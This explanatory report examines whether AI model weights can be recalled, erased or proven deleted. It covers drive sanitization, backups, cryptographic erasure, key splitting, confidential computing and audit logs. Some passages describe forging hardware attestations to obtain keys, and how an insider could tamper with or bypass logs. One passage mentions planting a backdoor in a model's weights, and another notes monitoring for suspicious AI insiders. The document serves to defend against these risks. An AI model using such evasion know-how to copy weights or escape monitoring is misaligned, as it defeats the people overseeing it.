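Researchers who study open-weight models largely agree that a developer can't take one back. Casper and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, write that there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". It adds that license terms are hard to enforce, and cites allegations that Meta's models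 were put to Chinese military use although the license prohibited it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that halting downloads can slow the spread of an open-weight model, even though its release "cannot be rolled back". The institute also suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one, so that people have less reason to look for the old version.

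Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, or about 100,000 a day. If a model spread at that rate from the start, a developer that withdrew it after a day would already have lost control of up to 100,000 copies, but would prevent another 100,000 downloads from the official page the next day. Some people would find a re-upload, while others would give up or choose a different model. A takedown is therefore more useful against casual users than against someone determined to get the model, who needs only one working link.

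For this reason, much of the research concerns what developers should do before a release. The UK institute recommends releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use it before making the weights public. It considers it especially important to test what people could make the model do by altering it, and to remove dangerous material from the training data.

University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* describes an experiment with the second of these. Researchers from Oxford, the UK institute and the research group EleutherAI removed 8–9% of a training dataset to keep out knowledge related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the finished model this knowledge with up to 25,000 papers on related topics. The model resisted this training more than ten times better than models protected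 by earlier methods, and did about as well as unfiltered models on standard tests. But Casper and colleagues cite another study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss, so success may depend on the details. Filtering has to happen before or during training, so it doesn't affect models already in circulation.

### Is it pointless to guard weights?

The security engineer Alec Muffett argues in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, a response to RAND's study of how to prevent theft, that protecting weights is a waste of effort if leaks are irreversible and eventually likely. He considers RAND's advice good practice for protecting a strategy document or a staff database, but useless for frontier models. He expects guarding their weights to become less important as the models improve, and compares attempts to protect them to past attempts to control Unix, cryptography, and copied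 music and films.

Muffett develops only the Unix example in detail. The US telephone company AT&T owned Unix, an operating system. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under strict legal terms, which people largely ignored. Programmers shared and hoarded copies from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, a free system that worked like Unix, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix later died out. Muffett concludes that companies do better by sharing their work widely and innovating faster than their rivals, and that companies relying on laws to protect their lead will lose it.

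He sees the same thing happening with AI, only faster. He says that less than two years after the LLaMA leak, people were running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 PCs. At 4 bits per weight, a model that size takes up about 336 gigabytes, so a cheap PC would probably run it slowly, but its owner would still have a model roughly ten times the size of the largest LLaMA.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the goods on Muffett's list were already widely distributed. AT&T gave universities the source code, record companies sold millions of discs, and many cryptographic methods were in published papers. A developer, however, can sell access to a hosted model without giving any customer the weights. LLaMA and miqu are closer to the Unix case, since both leaked after the developer had given copies to outsiders. Those leaks are good evidence that sharing weights with many people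 is risky, but much weaker evidence about weights that stay on a few well-guarded systems.

Linux is also an odd example of a failure to keep a secret, because its developers wrote new code that worked like Unix instead of copying AT&T's. It supports a different claim, that competitors will eventually build something as good. AI offers considerable evidence for this. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some leading closed models in certain categories.

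Whether a delay of that length is worthwhile depends on what the weights can do. A company only protecting its sales may gain little from a few months, and Muffett's advice to innovate faster could suit it. If a model can find serious software flaws, the same months could give defenders time to fix them before attackers have a comparable tool. Muffett's argument is about commercial competition, and he doesn't discuss this benefit.

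### The leaks nobody hears about

The known leaks are not a representative sample. The public knows about LLaMA and miqu because someone posted them where anyone could see them. If a government or rival company stole weights to use secretly, the developer might never notice, or might notice and not tell anyone. A leak that was quickly contained would probably not become public either, for example if an employee copied the weights to a personal drive, admitted it the next day and handed the drive over.

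Counting only the publicly known leaks can mislead. Suppose weights leak ten times. In two cases, someone posts them online. In five, a thief keeps them secret, and in the other three, the developer recovers the only leaked copy before it spreads. An outside observer would know only about the first two, and might wrongly conclude that leaks are rare and can never be contained. Nobody knows the real proportions.

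Reported withdrawals also tend to involve popular models. Journalists wrote about WizardLM-2 because people wanted it enough to put it back online. When a developer withdraws a little-known model, there may be no re-upload or news story, and the remaining copies may sit forgotten on a few disks. So the failures at Meta and Microsoft do not prove that every withdrawn model stays easy to find. But a developer that sees no re-uploads can't conclude that nobody kept a copy, since someone who wants to use the model privately has no reason to publish it.

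## Can a developer erase every copy it holds, backups included?

A model is easiest to delete if its developer never released it and nobody stole it. The imaginary developer with 251 copies is close to this position, because it controls all of them except the partner's. Its staff still have to work in the right order, because a copying job that is still running may put back a file they have just erased.

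### Stopping the copying and finding the copies

The first step is to stop everything that makes new copies. Training software saves checkpoints automatically, backup software runs on a schedule, and many storage systems automatically copy files between regions. Some deployment systems also download missing files again whenever a server restarts.

Staff then list every place where the weights might be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidance on erasing storage devices. The July 2025 draft of its latest revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), assumes an organization already knows where its data is and treats this step as outside its scope. But it warns that an organization that skips the step will probably lose control of some devices holding sensitive data. The Swiss officials who overlooked a set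 of the Tinner files made this mistake.

A search by checksum finds only exact copies, and misses even those if they are inside a compressed archive. So engineers also have to look for very large files, read the records of past training and testing jobs, and ask colleagues what they copied and where.

Before erasing anything, staff need to check whether they are allowed to. Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advise consulting the people responsible for privacy and records, because US federal agencies may destroy records only under set procedures. A company would ask its lawyers whether a court case or contract requires it to keep the model.

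The next step is to shut down the machines that serve the model, which clears the 150 copies in their memory. But serving machines often also keep the weights on their own drives so they can restart quickly. If each of the developer's 150 groups of processors does this, the earlier count left out 150 stored copies.

### Why deleting a file leaves its data behind

A computer keeps an index of where each file sits on a drive. An ordinary delete command removes the file's entry from the index and marks its space as free, but the data stays there until something else overwrites it. *Media Sanitization*, a guide from the storage industry association SNIA, warns that "deletion" may mean removing only a few of these entries. *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) reports experiments in which recovery software retrieved 100% of the data after ordinary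 delete commands in Windows and Linux.

Overwriting a file on a magnetic hard disk normally destroys the old data, because the new data is written in the same place. Overwriting is less reliable on solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in flash memory chips. A flash chip writes data in pages, often of about 16 kilobytes, but can erase only whole blocks, which may contain hundreds of pages. To change one page, the drive's controller writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and updates its internal map. The old page stays on the chip until the controller erases that block. Overwriting a weight file with zeros may therefore fill new pages with zeros and leave the weights in the old ones.

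SSDs also have more storage than their owners can use. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe an example drive with 1,024 gigabytes of flash, only 900 of which are available to the user. The controller moves data across all of the flash to spread the wear, so old data can remain in places that ordinary read and write commands don't reach.

### Clearing, purging and destroying a drive

NIST defines "sanitization" as making data infeasible to recover "for a given level of effort". It recognizes three methods, which differ in how much recovery effort they can withstand.

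| Method | What staff do | What it protects against | Can they reuse the drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrite every location that ordinary commands reach, or reset the device | Simple recovery through the drive's normal connection | Yes |
| Purge | Run a built-in command that erases all the storage, spare areas included, or destroys the drive's encryption key | Recovery with the best laboratory techniques | Usually |
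| Destroy | Melt, burn or disintegrate the drive | Recovery with the best laboratory techniques | No |

"Destroy" here applies to a single device, not to every copy of a file.

Engineers used to overwrite hard disks with different patterns, in as many as 39 passes. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard say this adds very little protection and recommend purging or destroying the disk instead. They warn that shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable in a laboratory, and they advise against shredding except for the least sensitive data. SNIA explains that a 2-millimeter square of a disk platter can still contain large amounts of recoverable data.

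Purging is difficult for a model developer mainly because the built-in commands normally erase a whole drive, and weight files usually sit on shared storage alongside other projects. Before purging, staff have to move the other projects' data to other drives without also moving the weights. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept that an organization may sometimes erase only part of a drive, but they prefer erasing all of it because data may have spilled into unexpected areas.

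### How well do the erase commands work?

*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) tested whether solid-state drives (SSDs) really erased data when told to. The team filled SSDs with a recognizable pattern, tried to erase it, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. The reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and the team estimated a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

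Researchers collected 12 drives, eight of which supported the standard built-in erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the team couldn't check the result. Of the other seven, four erased everything reliably. Two had a bug that made the command fail unless the drive had recently been reset, though they did return an error. The last drive reported success but left all its data intact and readable.

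In one study, overwriting an entire SSD twice was usually enough to erase it, but one drive still held about 1% of its data after 20 passes. Overwriting single files worked much worse. The researchers tried 13 published methods, including several government standards, and none worked in every case. In its worst run on an SSD, each method left between about 4% and 75% of the file. In a separate test with 1,000 small files, the drive held up to 16 outdated copies of some of them. The researchers also put seven flash chips in a degausser, a machine that wipes hard disks with a strong magnetic field, and all the data survived.

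Leftover fragments are less dangerous for weights than for a list of passwords, where one surviving line can do harm. Nobody can run a model from 4% of its weight file, but someone with nearly all of the file might be able to repair the gaps with further training. In the same experiments, an ordinary delete command left up to 91% of a file on an SSD.

Drives have improved since then. None of the 12 drives supported a newer command that erases every block, including the spare ones, because its standard was still a draft. According to SNIA, the current version also covers caches and spare areas, and can erase a whole SSD in seconds to minutes. Most modern SSDs also encrypt everything they store, so a drive can make its data unreadable by erasing the key. In 2022, the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 2883, a standard that sets out techniques for each type of drive. According to NIST's September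 26, 2025 announcement, the final revision of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* leaves most technical details to IEEE 2883 or another approved standard.

The results for 12 drives from 2011 therefore can't show how often today's drives fail. But two of the team's conclusions still hold. *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives*, a 2025 research survey, still describes overwriting by software as ineffective on SSDs. And Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that anyone who uses a built-in erase command has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly. A developer could purge and then melt the drives that held a particularly dangerous model.

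People also skip erasure altogether. Schneider, Lautner and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Lost Data*, examined 614 USB drives sold as new and recovered earlier users' data from 75 of them, or 12%. Manufacturers had probably reused old memory chips without wiping them. These were cheap promotional drives, most of them bought in 2018, so the rate doesn't apply to data-center equipment. The study does show that data can remain on a memory chip after the original device is thrown away.

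### Why backups resist deletion

Good backups make it hard to delete a model on purpose. Companies make backups so that they can recover from mistakes, fires and attacks. An attacker with an administrator's password can do anything the administrator can, so a good backup system has to withstand deletion commands even from the company's own staff.

A common rule of thumb is to keep three copies of important data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. Some organizations store backups on magnetic tape, where erasing one file without rewriting the rest is impractical. Some backup software saves space by storing identical pieces of data only once, and it can't remove a piece until no backup uses it. Cloud storage can keep earlier versions of a file after someone deletes the current one.

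Many backup systems can lock files for a fixed period, partly because ransomware gangs try to delete a victim's backups before demanding payment. Under the strictest settings, even the company's own administrators can't shorten the period. If a developer makes nightly backups with a 90-day lock and stops copying on March 1, the backup from the night of February 28 stays locked until May 29, even if staff erase everything else immediately. A developer that owns the hardware could destroy it sooner, but would lose everything else stored there.

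A legal hold can last much longer. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant evidence, even if its normal schedule would delete it. A dispute over a model's training data could make the weights evidence, and nobody can predict when the case will end.

Regulators have faced the same problem with personal data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) requires organizations to take steps to erase data from backups as well as live systems. ICO's *Right to erasure* accepts that the data may stay in a backup until newer data overwrites it, provided the organization puts it "beyond use" in the meantime. ICO's *The right to erasure and the right to restriction*, written for law enforcement bodies, requires them to at least put data beyond use where deletion is technically impossible.

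In 2012 the ICO set conditions for this, according to Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012). The organization had to have no intention of using the data, give no other organization access to it, protect it properly, and commit to deleting it once that became feasible. The ICO would then take no enforcement action over the data.

This compromise suits personal data better than it suits a dangerous model. An old address in a backup does little harm if nobody looks at it. A model is also harmless while nobody loads it, but a thief who takes the backup gets the complete model, and new managers could decide to restore it. A developer that puts weights beyond use has therefore withdrawn the model securely but not deleted it.

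### Copies on other people's machines

A developer that rents storage from a cloud company can delete files and backups through the company's software, but its staff can't reach the physical drives to melt them or run their purge commands. Chandramouli and Hibbard say that erasing the encryption key may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage. This works only if the developer encrypted the weights before storing them there.

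The partner in the imaginary example has to follow the same steps on its own systems, including backups. The developer can ask for written confirmation, and its contract may entitle it to an inspection. The developer still depends on how carefully the partner searches.

### Checking the result

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification, which means checking whether the erase command finished without errors, from validation, which means checking whether the method actually removed the target data. An SSD can pass verification but fail validation, for example if the overwrite missed its spare areas.

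Staff should then fill in a certificate for each drive with its serial number, the method and tool they used, and the names of those who checked the work. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that unless the developer also tracked its drives from the day they arrived, these certificates prove that staff erased certain drives, but not that they erased all of them. It is even harder to convince an outsider that the developer erased every drive.

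It also makes sense to repeat the search some weeks later, when machines that were switched off or under repair may be back on the network.

### The odds of missing one

Even a very careful team may miss something when there are many copies. Suppose the imaginary developer keeps three backups of each of its 50 stored files and checkpoints, instead of one. Leaving aside the partner's copy and any on the serving machines' own drives, it has 200 stored copies. If staff have a chance *p* of missing each of *n* copies, then:

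chance that at least one copy survives = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a developer holds 200 copies and has an independent 0.1% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the chance of missing each copy is 1%, the overall risk rises to 87%. To bring it down to 1%, staff would have to miss no more than about one copy in 20,000. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI developers overlook copies.

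The formula assumes that the misses are independent, so overlooking one copy doesn't make staff more likely to overlook another. In practice, one mistake in the inventory can affect many copies at once. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the inventory omits a backup site with 50 copies. The chance that at least one copy survives rises only from 18% to about 20%, but if the site is omitted, all 50 of its copies survive.

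A shared error also limits how much a second check can help. If another team checks the same list and catches nine out of ten copies that the first team missed, the risk from individual mistakes falls from 18% to about 2%. But no team using that list will visit the omitted site, so the total risk is still about 4%, and adding more teams could never reduce it below 2%. The developer would need to build a second list from different records, such as drive purchases, cloud storage bills and network logs, and investigate anything that appears on only one list.

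A careful developer can therefore be very confident of erasing the copies it knows of and controls, if it purges or melts the drives and waits for backup locks and legal holds to end. Most of the remaining risk comes from copies that nobody listed. Making fewer copies reduces that risk. With 20 copies instead of 200, the same 0.1% chance of missing each one gives a total risk of about 2%. But while the developer still wants the model, it has a strong reason to keep plenty of backups, because losing the weights could mean paying to train it again.

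## Can destroying a key disable every copy at once?

If a developer stores its weights only in encrypted form, nobody can use a file without the key, which is a short secret number. Destroying the key disables every encrypted copy at once, so the developer doesn't have to find them all. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure, and in principle it works on locked backups, forgotten disks and files already stolen.

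Destroying the key won't disable every copy if an unencrypted copy of the weights exists anywhere, if a copy of the key survives, or if someone breaks the cipher, the mathematical method that scrambles the data.

### From saving the weights to destroying the key

A developer that wants this option has to set it up before training starts:

1. The training software encrypts each checkpoint before writing it to storage. Every file has its own key, and one master key for the whole model encrypts all the file keys.
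2. The developer creates the master key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without revealing them.
3. A machine that needs to run the model sends evidence of its hardware and software. If the evidence meets the developer's conditions, the module unlocks the file key and the machine receives it over an encrypted connection.
4. To erase the model, the developer wipes the master key and shuts down every machine that holds a file key or decrypted weights.

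Wiping the master key would disable 101 of the imaginary developer's 251 copies at once, including the partner's, if all 101 had been encrypted from the start. The developer would still have to switch off the machines holding the other 150 in memory. Chandramouli and Hibbard say cryptographic erasure typically takes a fraction of a second. Unlike ordinary erasure, it immediately makes a backup unreadable even if nobody can delete that backup for 90 days, and it doesn't affect other projects on the same drives because they use different keys. A legal hold would still apply, since destroying the only key to a piece of evidence destroys the evidence.

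### Can the key itself be copied?

The developer now has to account for every copy of the key instead of every copy of the model. It will want some spare copies, because losing the key means losing the model. Suppose it keeps five and has an independent 0.1% chance of overlooking each one. The chance that at least one copy survives is about 0.5%, compared with 18% for the 200 copies of the weights in the earlier example.

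However, a key is much harder to search for than a weight file. A common type has 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so a 2-terabyte model is about 60 billion times as large. An employee can write the key on paper as 64 characters, or send it out without alerting a system that watches the network for large transfers. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that encryption software often keeps its keys in ordinary storage, where other programs can reach them. They advise against relying on cryptographic erasure for a device whose data or keys someone has backed up or deposited elsewhere, unless the organization is highly confident about how it stored and managed those keys.

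They also rule it out if sensitive data was on the device before encryption began, or if nobody knows whether it was. A developer that starts encrypting halfway through a training run therefore has to erase the earlier checkpoints by other means. If an engineer saves an unencrypted 4-bit version for a quick test, that version will still work after the key is destroyed. If an intruder has copied it, destroying the key could leave the intruder with the only working model.

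The cipher is the least likely of the three to fail. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A billion machines, each trying a billion keys a second, would need around 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. But a thief can keep an encrypted file indefinitely and wait for someone to discover a flaw in the cipher or the software. Large quantum computers would threaten the encrypted file less than the methods that machines commonly use to send each other keys. Someone who recorded such an exchange today might be able to extract the file key from it years later.

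### Splitting a key among five people

A developer can reduce the risk from any one keyholder by splitting the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. To let any three of five people rebuild a key *s*, the developer chooses two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and uses them to draw a curve:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Suppose the key is 7, *a* is 3 and *b* is 2. The five holders receive the values of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

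Two holders can't do this, because many different curves pass through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

The number of shares needed, called the threshold, determines which kind of accident is more likely. The table assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share and a separate 5% chance of letting a thief copy it, and that the holders' mistakes are independent.

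| Shares needed to rebuild the key | Chance of losing the key by accident | Chance that a thief can rebuild it | Shares to destroy in order to erase the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Under 0.0001% | 22.6% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | Under 0.0001% | 1 |

Even experts can set the threshold too high. In *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the security writer Bruce Schneier recounts a mistake by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a leading academic body in cryptography. For its 2025 election, the association divided the key material among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result. One of them irretrievably lost his key, so the association had to void the election. The encrypted votes still existed, but nobody could decrypt the result, which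 made the loss an accidental cryptographic erasure.

For the rerun, it required only two of the three shares, according to Turner, a journalist at the news site Digit. At a 5% loss rate per trustee, this would cut the chance of losing the key from about 14% to 0.7%. It would also raise the chance that a thief could obtain enough shares from about 0.01% to 0.7%.

Deliberately destroying a split key depends on the holders' honesty. If any three of five shares can rebuild the key, destroying three should be enough, because only two remain. But if one of those three holders secretly kept a copy, that copy and the two remaining shares could rebuild the key. Having all five holders destroy their shares is safer, since the key would then survive only if at least three of them had kept copies.

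Splitting also does little to protect a key in daily use. A commercial service restarts machines at all hours and can't wait for three people to meet each time. Its developer would more likely split the spare copy of the key and let an automated system use a complete copy, which would need separate protection.

### Why a running model is exposed

Encryption protects a stored file, but a GPU can't multiply encrypted numbers in the ordinary way. In a paper on running models confidentially, Anthropic explains that the computation needs full access to the weights. On an ordinary server, an administrator or an intruder with the same privileges could read the decrypted weights from memory and save them to a file that would still work after the key was destroyed.

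Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor creates a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the server's own operating system and administrators are not supposed to be able to read. NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, has extended the idea to its GPUs, which block outside access to part of their memory. Data is encrypted while it travels to and from the GPU, but the weights are still unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the model runs.

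Before sending a key to a distant machine, the developer also needs to know that the machine has this protection. The machine's chips produce an attestation, a signed report on their hardware and software, and the developer's software compares it with a list of approved versions. The GPU's signature depends on a secret key built into each GPU at the factory.

### What independent tests found

Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined this protection on NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). NVIDIA publishes few technical details, so they pieced the design together from patents, driver code and intercepted messages.

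They first scanned the GPU's control registers, small storage slots that outside software can use to inspect or configure the GPU. With the protection on, 99.78% of readings were zero, so most of the registers were hidden. Another 1,042 readings, or 0.02%, still returned values, and the team couldn't establish what all of those registers did.

They then found that NVIDIA's software encrypted the contents of commands passing between the processor and the GPU but left much of the accompanying information, such as the commands' status, readable. Someone in control of the server might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Some signals used in wiping GPU memory were also unprotected.

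None of the leaks the team listed exposed the weights themselves. But the team could not assess CUDA, the NVIDIA software that most AI programs rely on, because important parts of it are closed source. Their system also didn't support confidential computing across several GPUs at the time, so they tested only one GPU, while the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples would need at least seven.

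The technology did much worse in a second test. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the server processors that work alongside the GPUs. The researchers extracted the secret keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for a similar setup. The researchers could then forge reports, and they passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads without any protection. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that an attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, but the attack takes only three minutes.

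The demonstrations covered a blockchain system and a tool for hosting code notebooks, among other applications. The same forgery could in principle trick a developer into sending the key for its weights to an unprotected machine. The recipient could then decrypt and keep the weights, while the developer's records showed a normal, approved release.

Intel and AMD, the two main makers of server processors, consider such physical attacks out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the underlying weakness in its current chips with an update. They suggest releasing keys only to particular processors in buildings known to be secure. This would help against a stranger who rents out a server from home, but not against a partner who owns the building and wants the weights. Confidential computing therefore makes theft much harder for a remote intruder or a curious administrator,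 but offers weaker protection against anyone who can open the machine.

### Locking weights to approved machines

Several companies offer systems that combine encryption and attestation to give a developer some control over weights on a customer's computers. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design in which the developer hands over encrypted weights and a separate authority releases the key only to machines that pass attestation. NVIDIA says this stops administrators from reading the weights by normal means, but does not cover physical attacks, side channels (indirect clues such as timing) or a compromised key administrator.

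In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said the standard "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software and the hardware evidence a machine must provide. The developer signs it with the custodian, which runs the key service.

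To get the key, the customer's machine requests a single-use number, called a challenge, from this service. The machine includes the challenge in its attestation report, so it can't reuse an old one. If the report matches the manifest, the service encrypts the key so that only that machine can decrypt it.

Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the machine has to renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the machine must stop serving the model and wipe the key. A developer could therefore disable a cooperative partner's copy by refusing to renew the permission, without visiting the partner or asking for the file back. This would be harder on a closed network like the one at Los Alamos, because its machines can't contact an outside key service. The laboratory would probably have to run its own key service,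 and could then decide whether to keep the model running.

OPAQUE has not yet publicly shown the whole process working on real chips. Pogorelec reports that the public demonstration runs as one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 checks all pass, but they don't include cryptographic verification of GPUs. By its own account, OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies.

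Siddique acknowledges that the checks are a self-test, not independent certification. In his example, the service released the key to approved software and refused it to an altered version, but the test involved no model or protected hardware. He also notes that approved software may itself contain a function for exporting the weights, and attestation would then only confirm that the function is there. A program may also record a key as wiped without having removed it from memory.

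Corvex (2026), an AI infrastructure company, made much stronger claims for a similar product in March. Its co-chief executive, Seth Demsey, called the protection "a certainty". The product relies on NVIDIA's confidential computing and on Intel's TDX, the technology whose attestation keys Chuang and colleagues had already extracted. Demsey's claim is therefore far too strong, at least where the server's operator might be the thief.

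### Weights that are already public

Destroying a key cannot disable models whose weights are already circulating unencrypted, such as LLaMA, miqu and WizardLM-2. A developer could publish encrypted weights that work only on approved machines, but users could not freely inspect or alter them, so the release would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledge that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. They recommend cryptographic signatures, which let users confirm that a file matches the original but can't stop anyone from running an altered copy.

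Some researchers are instead trying to build models that resist alteration, so that people who have the weights cannot remove the safeguards or teach the model dangerous skills. If this works, some leaks would be less harmful, but people could still copy the model and use the abilities it already had.

Progress has been limited. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that people could undo the existing tamper-resistant training methods in minutes with dozens of training examples. The data filtering in the Oxford experiment was much harder to undo. Small changes to a finished model can have large effects. In an experiment described by Help Net Security, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe changed about 0.02% of a model's weights to plant a lasting backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off.

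## Can audit trails or proofs of erasure show that no copy is left?

A developer that has erased its drives and destroyed its keys may still have to convince a court, a customer or a rival government that no copy is left. If anyone finds a copy, the deletion has failed, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that it succeeded. Inspectors who search 10,000 drives may have missed a copy on another drive, or someone may have moved it onto a drive they had already checked.

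An inspector can study records of how people and software copied the weights, or test particular machines for old data. Inspectors can't tell whether copies exist elsewhere by checking for missing material, as they would at a plutonium plant, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A signed certificate of deletion is also weak evidence, since companies have signed false ones.

### What an audit trail records

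An audit trail is a record of who or what read, copied, moved or erased a file, and when. One entry might show that at 2:14 a.m. on March 3, a backup program read all 2 terabytes of a weight file and sent them to another region. Storage systems, network equipment and the service that releases keys can each keep its own log. If the logs cover every machine that ever held the weights, an investigator can follow each copy from its creation to its erasure.

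Nearly all the log entries will be legitimate. If each of the imaginary developer's 150 groups of serving machines reloads the model once a day, the log will record 54,750 complete reads a year, and a thief needs only one to copy the model. Software therefore has to match every read with an approved job. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a plan to centralize logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by insiders, including other AI systems.

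A thief with enough access might edit the log too. Developers can make such edits detectable with chained hashes. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. The logging software calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who wrote down hash 100 before the change will get a different number when they recalculate the chain.

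Without that independent note, an administrator who controls the whole log could alter entry 40, recalculate everything after it and present a chain with no visible break. To guard against this, the developer can regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control. If it does so every hour, an administrator has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025), a proposal for proving that a jointly trained model has forgotten someone's data, describes a similar arrangement in which a shared ledger stores hashes of the model updates, while the encrypted updates are stored elsewhere.

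*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that keeps a detailed log of a training run. Each 32-byte record contains settings for one small batch of data, such as the random seed, and a simple checksum that catches accidental damage. Cryptographic hashes identify the complete log files. Using the log, an earlier checkpoint and the training data, the system rebuilt a model of about 2.8 billion parameters bit for bit. It can't do this if the developer didn't record the necessary details during training.

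A log that detailed makes it harder for a developer to destroy the model later, because anyone who has the log, the data and a suitable checkpoint can recreate the same weights if they can repeat the computation. The developer would have to keep enough of the log to prove what happened to each copy, but erase the material that makes an exact replay possible.

### Copies that never enter the log

Chained hashes protect entries already in the log, but they can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every copy. Someone might remove a drive from a rack or connect a device to an unmonitored maintenance port. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that even with tamper-proof logs, an attacker might extract weights through a side channel, such as a chip's power use. A developer could do this to its own hardware much more easily than an outsider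 could.

The developer's staff may also control what goes into the log. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check whether a model has forgotten particular training data, describes this weakness in one family of methods. A model owner with full access to the training logs can swap data points and produce false records that pass verification, without retraining the model. An administrator who can switch off logging on one machine for half an hour might not need to forge any records to hide a copy of the weights.

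Logs also omit copies made before logging began, and old entries may be gone by the time anyone needs them. Suppose an intruder copies the weights on January 10 and the developer discovers the break-in on June 1. If the developer keeps logs for 90 days, its records start on March 3 and contain no trace of the theft. Average detection times can't rule out such a case, because they cover only the intrusions that someone eventually found.

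### How much reassurance is a clean log?

A log without any suspicious entries still lowers the probability of a leak. The size of the reduction depends on how likely a leak was beforehand, *p*, and on the share of leaks that the log would catch, *d*. If the log never raises a false alarm, then:

chance of a leak after a clean log = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has leaked the weights, and the logs would show 80% of leaks. Out of 1,000 developers in this position, 50 would have had a leak, and the logs would show 40 of them. The other 10 would have clean logs, as would the 950 that had no leak. A developer with clean logs therefore has a 10 in 960 chance of an undetected leak, or about 1%. If the logs would show only 30% of leaks, clean logs lower the chance of a leak from 5% to 3.6%.

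| Chance of a leak before checking | Logs catch 30% | Logs catch 80% | Logs catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 1.0% |

People who disagree about how likely a copy was before the check can draw very different conclusions from the same log. A developer that trusts its staff may start at 5%. A rival government that suspects the developer of hiding a copy may start at 50%, and may also doubt that the developer's own logs would catch more than 30% of deliberate copies. After a clean log, the government would still put the chance that a copy exists at 41%.

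The catch rate is hard to measure. A developer could hire testers to smuggle out dummy files. If the logs caught eight of ten attempts, the best estimate would be 80%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A starting risk of 5% would then fall to between 0.1% and 2.8%. Real thieves may also use methods that the testers didn't think of.

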